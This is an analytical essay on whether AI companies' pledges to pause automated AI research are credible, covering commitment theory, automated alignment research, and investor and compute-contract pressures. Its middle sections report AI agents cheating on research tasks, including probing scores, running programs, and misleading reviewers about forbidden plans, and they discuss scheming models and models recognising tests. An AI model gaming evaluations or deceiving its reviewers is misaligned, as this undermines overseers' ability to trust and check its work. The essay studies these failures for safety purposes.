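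A company can avoid pausing without openly breaking its pledge. It may delay declaring that it has reached its goal, interpret an ambiguous test in its own favour, or revise the pledge before it applies.

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling described a similar weakness in threats. He argued that a threat loses force if its limits are not "carefully and objectively defined", because neither side will want it carried out when the time comes. He recommended attaching commitments to visible acts, even if those acts do not matter in themselves. For example, a rule might penalise carrying weapons rather than using them. An AI company could promise not to start a training run above a stated amount of computing power until an outside auditor had approved it. Outsiders could check this more easily than a promise about recursive self-improvement.

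Schelling also advised splitting a large commitment into small ones. He suggested stopping a man from kicking a dog by threatening a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it. Automation also advances in steps, so a company could promise a short delay and an outside review each time AI took over another tenth of its research work. Each delay would do the company little harm, and outsiders would learn early whether it kept its word. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research is small enough to serve as a first commitment of this kind.

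### What continuing is worth

A firm that built an automated researcher would have much to lose by stopping, because the system would make further research faster and cheaper, and rivals would probably be close to having one too. Kaplan cited competition when Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge, telling *Time* that unilateral commitments did not seem to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

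A company that halted would lose only what it could have gained by continuing immediately, not the whole value of an automated researcher. It would keep its existing models and customers, and could resume once it had better safeguards. The loss might be small if the safeguards took two months and rivals stopped as well, but the company could lose its place among the leaders if the safeguards took a year and nobody else stopped.

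A system that can design its own successor is worth more than a coding agent, but it can also do more damage. The premise that continuing is worth more than ever is therefore probably true, but we can't draw a conclusion from it without comparing the extra gain with the extra risk.

### What a breach would cost

Schelling noted that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. This right gives a company the power to make a promise. A bank, for example, lends to a company partly because it could take the company to court.

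A voluntary pause pledge usually gives nobody the power to enforce it. Fifteen leading AI companies made commitments to the White House on the same voluntary basis in 2023 and said they intended to follow them until regulation covered the same issues, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on safety frameworks in their laws, which may make some breaches more expensive.

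A company that breaks its pledge can lose its reputation even where the law provides no penalty. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's old pause commitment gave the company more to lose, because releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators. But Schelling pointed out that staking a reputation on a promise works only if people can observe both the promise and the outcome. Outsiders can see little of the research inside an AI company.

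For a reputation to make a promise credible, it also has to matter in later dealings. Schelling argued that many agreements hold because each side values future agreements more than the immediate gain from cheating. A company that expected the first automated researcher to decide who wins the race might think it would need other people's trust much less afterwards.

Negotiators who back down also look for an excuse, and according to Schelling the best one is a persuasive reinterpretation of the original commitment. OpenAI's promise to halt "further development" leaves room for this because it can be read in two ways.

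The reaction to Anthropic's 2026 revision gives some idea of the reputational damage. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a matter of trust and asked to what extent the company had broken its promises. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments, though both writers came to see the new policy more favourably after studying it. Anthropic evidently considered this damage bearable. But the company made the change openly and before it had to pause, so the episode is weak evidence of how people would react to a breach that it had tried to hide.

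### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether or not they mean it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains why such statements often fail to persuade: people discount a statement of intent if they know the speaker has a reason to bluff. A costly signal can solve this problem if someone who did not mean it would be unlikely to accept the loss it involves. AI companies have a reason to bluff, because a pledge to stop can attract staff who care about safety and reassure legislators years before the company has to stop anything.

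CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguished four kinds of costly signal in a 2023 brief on AI:

- Tying hands: making a public commitment that will cost the sender something if it backs down
- Sunk costs: paying at the start, for example by building large testing facilities
- Instalment costs: continuing to pay in future, for example for regular checks on how data centres use their chips
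- Reducible costs: paying at the start for something that may later recover its cost, such as AI models that people can interpret more easily

With a pause pledge, a company tries to tie its own hands. OpenAI's new monitoring is closer to an instalment cost, since it takes extra computing power for as long as it runs. A company that did not care about safety would probably avoid the expense. But the expense is better evidence that OpenAI wants to catch misbehaviour than that it would pause, and good monitoring could even make continuing easier to justify.

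In Schelling's example of a stronger commitment, a buyer improves his bargaining position by making it too expensive to change his mind. He thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

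An AI company could do something similar by depositing $5 billion with a third party and agreeing to forfeit the money if it trained a more capable model before an independent auditor approved. Schelling also saw that such an arrangement could fail if someone persuaded the third party to cancel the bet, so he suggested betting with several people to make renegotiating harder. An AI company could divide its deposit among several independent bodies for the same reason.

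### A model of the decision

A small model brings these considerations together. Suppose a company has reached the threshold without the safeguards it promised. It keeps its pledge if

*pD* + *qS* ≥ *b*

Here *b* is what the company gains by continuing now instead of waiting, *p* is the extra chance of a serious accident if it continues, and *D* is what the accident would cost the company. The variable *q* is the chance that others detect and punish the breach, and *S* is the size of the punishment. The left side is the expected cost of breaking the pledge.

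Suppose a company would gain $10 billion (*b*) by continuing, with a 2% chance (*p*) of an accident costing $200 billion (*D*), and the punishment for breaking its pledge is $8 billion (*S*). The expected cost of an accident is $4 billion, so the expected punishment must be at least $6 billion for the company to stop. That requires the chance of punishment (*q*) to be at least 75%. At 50%, the expected punishment is $4 billion and the company continues, while at 80% it is $6.4 billion and the company stops.

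The table changes one or two of the values at a time. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Situation | *pD* | *qS* | Total | *b* | Does the company stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment at even odds (*q* = 0.5) | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 | No |
| Punishment likely (*q* = 0.8) | 4 | 6.4 | 10.4 | 10 | Yes |
| Punishment likely, but continuing is worth twice as much | 4 | 6.4 | 10.4 | 20 | No |
| Punishment likely, but a rival would cause most of the risk anyway (*p* = 0.005) | 1 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 10 | No |
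| Punishment at even odds, but rivals visibly pause too (*b* = 6) | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | Yes |

The reckless-rival case represents Anthropic's reason for making its pledge conditional. If another developer is likely to cause the accident anyway, stopping protects the company much less. Even certain punishment would not be enough in this example, because 1 + 8 is less than 10.

Information about competitors matters because when rivals pause, *b* falls from 10 to 6 and the necessary chance of punishment falls from 75% to 25%. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage argues that it is easier to play safe when you know others are doing so, and expects more corner-cutting if developers cannot credibly signal that they are playing safe.

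The company's own estimate of the danger matters just as much. If its executives put the chance of an accident at 5% instead of 2%, *pD* equals 10 and they stop without outside pressure. Executives who want to continue may easily believe the lower figure, and nobody can reliably measure this kind of risk.

The model also includes only the company's own losses. Suppose an accident would cost everyone else $2 trillion. If the chance of an accident is 2%, the expected harm to others is $40 billion, four times what the company gains by continuing. This harm affects the company's decision only if its leaders care about it or if somebody makes the company pay for it.

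Many leaders probably do care, and some people keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them. A company run by such people would stop even if it had more to gain by continuing, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they are dealing with one.

### Intending to do what one will have no reason to do

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) is about this kind of intention. In it, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A perfectly reliable brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by morning. You do not have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

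By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will not change that. You will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. If you realise this tonight, it is hard to see how you can intend to drink. Kavka concluded that our reasons for action limit what we can intend, just as evidence limits what we can believe.

According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, most philosophers accept that an ordinary rational person could not intend to drink the toxin simply by deciding to, though some disagree. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argued that it can be rational to carry out a plan because it was rational to adopt it. Mele (1996) criticised both solutions in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*.

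A pause pledge can have the same structure. The company gets much of the benefit early, as trust and goodwill, while the burden comes later, when it has to stop. If its leaders can already foresee that they will have no good reason to stop, they may be unable to make the pledge sincerely, even if they want to.

A pledge to stop differs from Kavka's toxin puzzle in two important ways. First, drinking the toxin achieves nothing, but stopping an unsafe system might prevent a disaster, so a company that takes the danger seriously can intend to stop without any puzzle. Second, Kavka's billionaire forbids outside incentives, such as a contract to give all your money to a political party you dislike if you don't drink. AI companies are free to make such arrangements. A company that refuses all of them gives outsiders some reason to doubt its pledge, although it may also worry about binding itself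 to the wrong thing.

Outsiders cannot tell with certainty whether a company means its pledge. Wapner (2024) examines a version of the puzzle with a fallible lie detector and cites estimates that real ones classify both true and false statements correctly about 70% to 80% of the time. Suppose that half of all companies making a pause pledge mean it, and that outsiders correctly classify 75% of both the sincere and the insincere ones. A company they judge sincere is then 75% likely to be so. Judging a company from its blog posts and interviews is probably less accurate than that, and its leaders may change before the pledge applies.

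### Pledges that were not meant to produce a halt

Karnofsky partly concedes the sceptical conclusion in his defence of Anthropic's new policy. He writes that a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal" of the approach he helped design in 2023. One of its main purposes was to make companies work urgently on safeguards to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had published. The prospect of embarrassment could have this effect even on a company that would never have paused.

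There is some evidence that Anthropic's policy improved its safeguards. Karnofsky believes that without something very much like the policy, the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The work required many departments with other priorities to cooperate, and the policy gave them a shared target. But the urgency disappeared when Anthropic turned to the next level of safeguards. These seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers, which Karnofsky thought the company could not achieve in time without something like a pause, potentially for years. A pledge apparently motivates people best when the safeguard is difficult but achievable.

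GovAI researchers Williams and Freund think a unilateral pause would have been a credible signal of serious danger and could have prompted others to act. Karnofsky disagrees because he expects a long period, like the one Anthropic went through with its biology tests, when a company can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. A company that paused during that period might seem to be raising a false alarm. He accepts that a unilateral pause could someday be the best way to warn others, but does not want Anthropic to commit to it in advance. His argument for flexibility is reasonable, but without a commitment, outsiders cannot count on a halt.

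### Pachocki's defence of pursuing RSI

Pachocki's essay of 6 September 2026 is OpenAI's most direct attempt to reconcile its goal with its warnings. Based on internal results, Pachocki strongly expects that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement (RSI). OpenAI is focusing its research on RSI because "it is the only way to remain at the frontier". Yet Pachocki does not think greatly accelerating the research, especially in the short term, is the right choice for the research community as a whole.

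In the essay, Pachocki wants developers to manage the process both by steering automated research towards alignment, monitoring and ways to keep people involved, and by coordinating to slow down. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety requirements, which he wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce. In the meantime, OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

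Read charitably, this position is consistent, because it describes a collective action problem like the one Anthropic cited when it revised its policy. A manufacturer can likewise lobby for pollution limits that it would not adopt alone. Pachocki is asking governments to make OpenAI's promise more credible than OpenAI can make it alone. In the model, mandatory requirements would do this by raising the chance and size of punishment for every company and reducing what each one gained by continuing.

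Pachocki also gives a non-commercial reason to continue, which is that powerful, aligned AI may be necessary to secure infrastructure and defend people against dangerous AI. He warns against using this as an excuse for recklessness. Kahn calls the reasoning circular because it offers more powerful AI as the answer to the dangers of powerful AI. That is probably too harsh, since a defender can need better tools when an attacker has them. But the argument has no natural stopping point, because each new generation of AI creates a need for a stronger defence.

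The more serious problem is that the reason for pursuing RSI is also a reason not to stop. If OpenAI must pursue it to remain at the frontier, even though this may not be the right collective choice, then stopping alone would mean leaving the frontier. The pressure to continue would be greatest when the pledge applied. Pachocki describes a similar decision to scale up around 2017, when OpenAI sought far more computing power than it had planned because it saw no other way to remain at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI.

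虎嗅网's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a Chinese commentary, argues more bluntly that someone who claims both that they must be fastest and that everyone should slow down can act only on the first claim. This goes too far, since OpenAI had already put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026) points out that the essay announced no immediate slowdown. The promise also includes no test, date or outside judge for "as needed", so it has the kind of vague limit that Schelling warned about.

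The Chinese commentary also shows how a rival may hear such a call. It argues that slowing down would keep those behind from catching up, that shared standards would entrench the leaders' position in law, and that China should keep its own pace. Competitors have reason to suspect a bluff, because a leading company gains if they slow down. OpenAI would be easier to believe if it visibly gave something up first, for example by publishing the monitoring result that would stop its next large training run and letting an outside auditor decide whether that result had occurred.

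## Automated alignment research as a reason to continue

Competition is not the only reason companies give for continuing to automate AI research. They also say that the safety of future systems may depend on it. The argument has three steps:

1. Aligning AI systems much smarter than people is too hard, or would take too long, for human researchers alone.
2. An AI system that can do AI research can also do alignment research.
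3. A company that stops at that capability therefore gives up its best means of making stronger systems safe.

If the argument for automated alignment research is sound, a pledge to pause once AI can automate AI R&D would stop a company just as it gained the help it needed with alignment.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a detailed case for automated alignment research in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. People could do all the alignment research themselves, or they could first build an AI that can safely do this research at least as well as the top human experts. He calls this AI an "alignment MVP", after the software term "minimum viable product". Building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would be one. So if people could succeed alone,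 they could also succeed by the second route, and probably faster.

However, whether human research would "take too long" depends on how soon the dangerous systems arrive, which is partly up to the companies. With a twenty-year pause, people might do much more of the work themselves. Carlsmith favours automation largely because he doubts that the world could sustain a long pause. The argument is weaker when an AI company uses it to justify its own speed, because the company is helping to create the shortage of time.

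### From Superalignment to the automated AI researcher

OpenAI adopted this plan in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it at scale with vast amounts of computing power. The team planned to check the system by having AI help evaluate other AI, searching automatically for bad behaviour, and deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, put the deadline at mid-2027 in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

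OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after forming it, in May 2024, when both leaders had already resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, cited half a dozen sources who said the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A company that uses future safety research as a reason to continue asks others to trust that it will fund that research, and OpenAI's record on this is poor.

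Some of the work continued at Anthropic. The Superalignment team had published experiments, before it closed, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, whom Fortune (2024) listed among the researchers leaving OpenAI, later co-wrote an Anthropic study that gave the same problem to AI agents.

By September 2026 OpenAI had also revived the plan in a different form, writing that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". In 2023 alignment was the automated researcher's whole purpose, but now it is one use of a general system that would also make models more capable. One reason Pachocki gives for wanting the help is that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations, and he thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI.

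### What automated researchers have achieved

The evidence that AI can do alignment research has improved a great deal since 2023. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A small model labels training examples, with some mistakes, and a larger model has to learn from them. The small model stands in for people, and the larger one for an AI that is smarter than its supervisors. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

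(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score if trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

For example, if the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap, or 0.5.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task about which chat replies people prefer, and their best result was 0.23. AI agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and, less well, on coding (0.47). Their second-best method worked on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

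When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They tested only one idea in a simple way, so this isn't strong evidence against the approach. It does suggest that agents can find tricks that suit particular small models and datasets.

The agents also cheated. Some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether their score rose. On the coding task, where the student was supposed to learn to judge programs from the teacher's labels, agents ran the programs instead. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

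A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on reducing ten known problems in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). An agent could train a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, see the score and try again. The score was a geometric mean across several tests, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero, however well it did on the others. For each of the ten problems, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

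For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. But the ability to make so many attempts is much of what makes agents useful, and they cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

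One trial in the study comes closer to what companies have in mind, which is for today's AI to align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%. This is impressive for such a small effort, but the two models were close in ability, and the researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

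Other work automates smaller parts of safety research. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design better probes (detectors that read a model's internal activity) and to find prompts that defeat a model's defences. AlphaEvolve repeatedly has language models modify the best programs found so far.

These results depend on people having first decided what to measure. Chen and colleagues found that giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that people are still pivotal in coming up with ideas, but its agents were creating benchmarks instead of trying to score well on existing ones. The two findings are compatible if agents are good at reaching a target but much worse at choosing one. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that current agents could not locate cheating in research well enough, a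 skill they would need to supervise one another.

### Whether people can check the work

Alignment research is of little use if nobody can tell whether it is right, and the AI that produced it may be misaligned. Carlsmith describes two ways to check it. Evaluators can examine the output, for example by reading a paper and repeating its experiments. They can also examine the process that produced it, including how the AI researcher was trained and whether it behaves honestly elsewhere. Similarly, someone who can't follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because of who wrote it.

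People normally judge research by both its output and the process that produced it. A scientist reading a colleague's paper checks some of the results and assumes that the colleague tried to get the rest right. That assumption is harder to justify for an AI. An AI that is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goals, could behave well in tests to mislead anyone studying the process. The evaluator would then have to rely mostly on the output.

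Chen and colleagues used both kinds of check. They scored each trained model on hidden data and had other copies of Claude read the agents' code and reasoning for signs of cheating. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. However, the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and the count excludes any cheating that went undetected.

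Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating research that people can check through experiments or mathematics. He is more worried about conceptual research, such as deciding which dangers to look for or whether a safety plan makes sense, because people check it mainly by thinking and arguing about it. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the methods for checking everything else. If the AIs might be scheming, he would use them only for work that people can check very reliably, and only as a temporary measure.

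The UK AI Security Institute is less confident. Its paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that the plan could fail even if no AI is scheming. In its account, each generation of AI helps people judge whether the next is safe, which requires judgements that people often get wrong, such as how much a laboratory test reveals about real-world behaviour. If developers train an AI to produce research that reviewers approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss.

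They also warn that combining studies can create false confidence if the studies share a false assumption. Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and then ten studies all suggest that it is safe. Each study would always clear a safe model and would clear a scheming one half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten depend on the same false assumption and would clear any model. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 9%, even though nobody has made a mistake in any single study. Copies of one AI are especially likely to share assumptions because they had the same training.

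Another difficulty is that automated researchers could produce far more work than people can read. Lermen (2026) estimates in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that 10,000 AI researchers could write about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A thousand people reading full time would read about 100 million words a day. This comparison overstates the problem, since a supervisor doesn't need to read every draft and failed attempt. But someone has to pick out the parts that matter, and if an AI does that, people have to trust the AI.

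On present evidence, people can make good use of an AI researcher that isn't fully trustworthy when they can test its results on data it has never seen. They are much less able to check an AI's overall conclusion that its successor is safe, but a company deciding whether to end a pause would need that kind of conclusion.

### Whether safety work speeds up as much

Even reliable automated alignment research could leave the world less safe if the same AI sped up capability research more. Lermen thinks it probably would, because gains in capability are easier to measure and verify. Bowkis and colleagues don't make this forecast, but they also point out that capability research gets quicker and clearer feedback. A developer can train a model, measure its coding ability and adjust the training, but safety researchers have to use indirect tests because nobody can safely release a possibly misaligned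 superintelligence to see whether it causes a disaster.

Those tests are also becoming less reliable. Lermen cites an Anthropic report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which probes of the model's internal activity detected signs that it recognised a test in 29% of transcripts, though the model mentioned this in only about 1%. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it otherwise would, but it can't fake the ability to solve a hard mathematics problem. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take much longer than their half-hour training runs.

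Carlsmith argues that capability research suffers from cheating and flattery too, so companies have a commercial reason to solve these problems, and the solutions should help alignment research. But he worries that the solutions may come too late, after AI progress has become very fast.

A rough calculation shows why relative speed matters. Suppose that a dangerous system is five years away at the present pace, and that the safety work it requires would also take five years. AI then takes over 90% of capability work but only 50% of safety work, and does its share of each ten times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the dangerous system arrives in just under one year, while the safety work takes two and three quarter years and so finishes almost two years too late. If the company used the AI only for safety work, that work would finish more than two years before the dangerous system arrived.

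The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out limits on computing power, but it shows a gap in the argument for continuing. AI's usefulness for alignment is a reason to use it for alignment research. It supports using AI to build stronger models only if the safety work requires them.

### When the argument would favour stopping

Once a company has an AI that matches the best human alignment researchers, it has the help that continuing development was meant to provide. It would be natural to stop building stronger models at that point and use the existing one for alignment research. But a stronger model would probably be better at that research, so the company could give the same reason for building each new generation.

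People who oppose a pause sometimes ask how anyone would know when it was safe to end one. The online essay *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* replies that the question applies equally to continuing. Each time a company builds a larger model, it learns that the last one did not cause a catastrophe, which is little evidence about whether the next one will.

Carlsmith considers extra time extremely valuable even if automation succeeds, because rushing alignment research during an intelligence explosion would be very dangerous. He does not use the argument to reject restraint. OpenAI likewise writes that the possible benefits for alignment do not necessarily mean it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement (RSI).

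A company could limit when this argument justifies training a stronger model. Before training one, it could state which alignment problem its current model has failed to solve after a serious attempt, and why a stronger model would help. It could also agree to stop if safety results arrive faster than people can check them. Anthropic already expects evaluation, rather than the supply of ideas, to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. A more capable model that produced more ideas would do little to relieve that bottleneck.

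### A pause that exempts safety research

One compromise is to pause training that makes models more capable but let existing models keep working on safety. This answers much of the argument for continuing, because the company keeps its automated researcher and gives up only the next, stronger one. Fudan University says Anthropic's 2026 proposal for a coordinated pause had a similar aim, to give alignment research and institutions time to adapt.

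The April and August experiments suggest that existing models could do plenty of alignment research during a pause, though some failures may appear only in more capable models. But the trial with Claude Opus 4.8 involved training a new model, so a strict ban on training new models would have ruled out that trial, which was the experiment most relevant to aligning a successor.

Deciding what counts as safety research is harder. Suppose a company uses 80,000 chips for capability research and 20,000 for safety. One of its models reaches the threshold, so the company announces a pause and moves all 80,000 to safety. Six months later, its model follows complicated instructions better, cheats less on coding tasks and flags uncertainty more often. Every project had a sincere safety purpose, but the company now has a much better AI researcher than when it paused.

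Learning from human feedback shows how easily this could happen. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. It is an alignment technique because it makes models behave more as people intend, but Pachocki says it was also key to training early AI assistants. He gives it as an example of how progress in alignment has been intertwined with AI progress in general. Weak-to-strong supervision could have a similar effect, since a company that can train models on tasks people can't grade well can teach them many new skills.

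The table suggests how an exemption might treat different projects.

| Project | Benefit for safety | Benefit for capability | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes for an existing model | Detect deception or misuse | Usually small | Allow |
| Tests for cheating and sabotage | Reveal failures | May show developers what to improve | Allow, with limits on who sees the results |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Prepares people to supervise smarter AI | Could train models on tasks that are hard to grade | Allow on small models |
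| Human feedback for the newest model | Makes it follow people's intentions | Makes it a more useful researcher | Require outside approval |

A company could also test how each method affects a model's abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly lowered a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. An exemption could also exclude methods that significantly raise such scores. This rule would be easy to apply, but three tests would miss many abilities, including skill at AI research. The rule would probably also have excluded learning from human feedback, one of the most useful alignment methods so far. A less restrictive rule would let researchers develop such methods on small models but forbid the company to apply them to its most capable model until the pause ended.

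The exemption would also need exact rules for computing power, as the Superalignment promise shows. One of Kahn's sources said the team was never told whether 20% meant that share every year for four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Lermen cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If OpenAI's grew at that rate, a fifth of its 2023 capacity would be about 0.6% of its total three years later.

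In the example, the company would therefore have to promise a share of its current capacity and account for all 100,000 chips, including any it used to serve customers. Otherwise it could pause work on one model and move the chips to another. OpenAI's researchers partly did this when the company restricted work on Astra.

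## Investors, financing and directors' duties

A company that wanted to pause might already have made commitments to others that make that difficult. Discussions of this problem often conflate three claims: that investors expect automated AI research, that contracts commit companies to spending planned around it, and that the law forbids directors to give up profit for safety. Disappointed investors can sell their shares and unpaid suppliers can demand their money, but only a legal prohibition would prevent the company from choosing to pause.

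### What companies have told investors

In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO). Fortune (2026) reported that, at about the same time, Altman set out three big goals, including building an automated AI researcher. Wealth Professional's *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent* called the accompanying essay by Altman and Pachocki "implicitly, an investor pitch". Forrester's *OpenAI’s Proposed IPO Opens a Trifecta of Opportunities For Them* described the automated researcher as the engine of OpenAI's plan and AGI as the prize that "makes the whole IPO make sense".

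Anthropic sold its shares in November. Automated research is central to its prospectus, the document that tells share buyers about a business and its risks. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

But Anthropic also warned investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and that misaligned behaviour could undermine this work (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In an amendment on 2 November, it added that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It also cautioned that safety measures might slow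 it relative to competitors and reduce its revenue growth (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*). Shareholders would therefore find it hard to argue that a pause had surprised them.

In June, Axios suggested in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because its directors must consider more than profit. Anthropic later priced its stock at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, Ortutay reported in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (2026). Investors bought at that price, which gives little sign of such a discount.

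It is harder to tell how much of that price depends on automated research. Companies list many possibilities in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic has a large ordinary business. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from businesses that pay by usage. Someone could buy the shares simply because the coding tools sell well. The link is much more direct at a start-up such as Recursive Superintelligence, whose central purpose is automated research.

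On 30 November Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks, and the company's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). At the IPO valuation, that rise is worth about $105 billion. The delay may not have caused it, because Amodei also proposed new rules for the whole industry in the essay, and rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough at Anthropic had spread over the weekend. The reaction suggests that shareholders can tolerate a short delay, but it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a year's halt.

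### What the computing contracts require

OpenAI's spending figures measure different things, so they are easy to misread. The table's figures come from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East for October 2025; Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) for February and July; Bulios' *OpenAI's IPO century* for March; and AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) for November.

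| Date | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Total cost of owning about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity |
| February 2026 | $600 billion | Computing target given to investors |
| March 2026 | $665 billion | Projected computing spending through 2030 |
| July 2026 | $856 billion | Computing figure in a presentation to investors |
| November 2026 | $730 billion | Outside count of signed contracts |

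OpenAI can change its plans, so only its signed contracts bind it. Oracle's $300 billion and Microsoft's $250 billion make up about three quarters of the November total. AIStockWire counts contracts at face value, even when that value is an upper limit OpenAI may never reach, and most of OpenAI's contracts have no publicly known cancellation terms. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much OpenAI could avoid paying if it paused.

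Anthropic had to disclose more when it sold shares. It has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, including deals that require it to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a minimum amount whether or not it uses the chips. Anthropic can leave any of these three deals if the supplier seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach. A pause that Anthropic chose would not be a breach by the supplier, so Anthropic would still have to pay.

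However, Anthropic could make these minimum payments for chips without training stronger models on them. It could use the chips for customers or safety research, or leave them idle. The pressure comes from owing these payments without secure income to cover them. Many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

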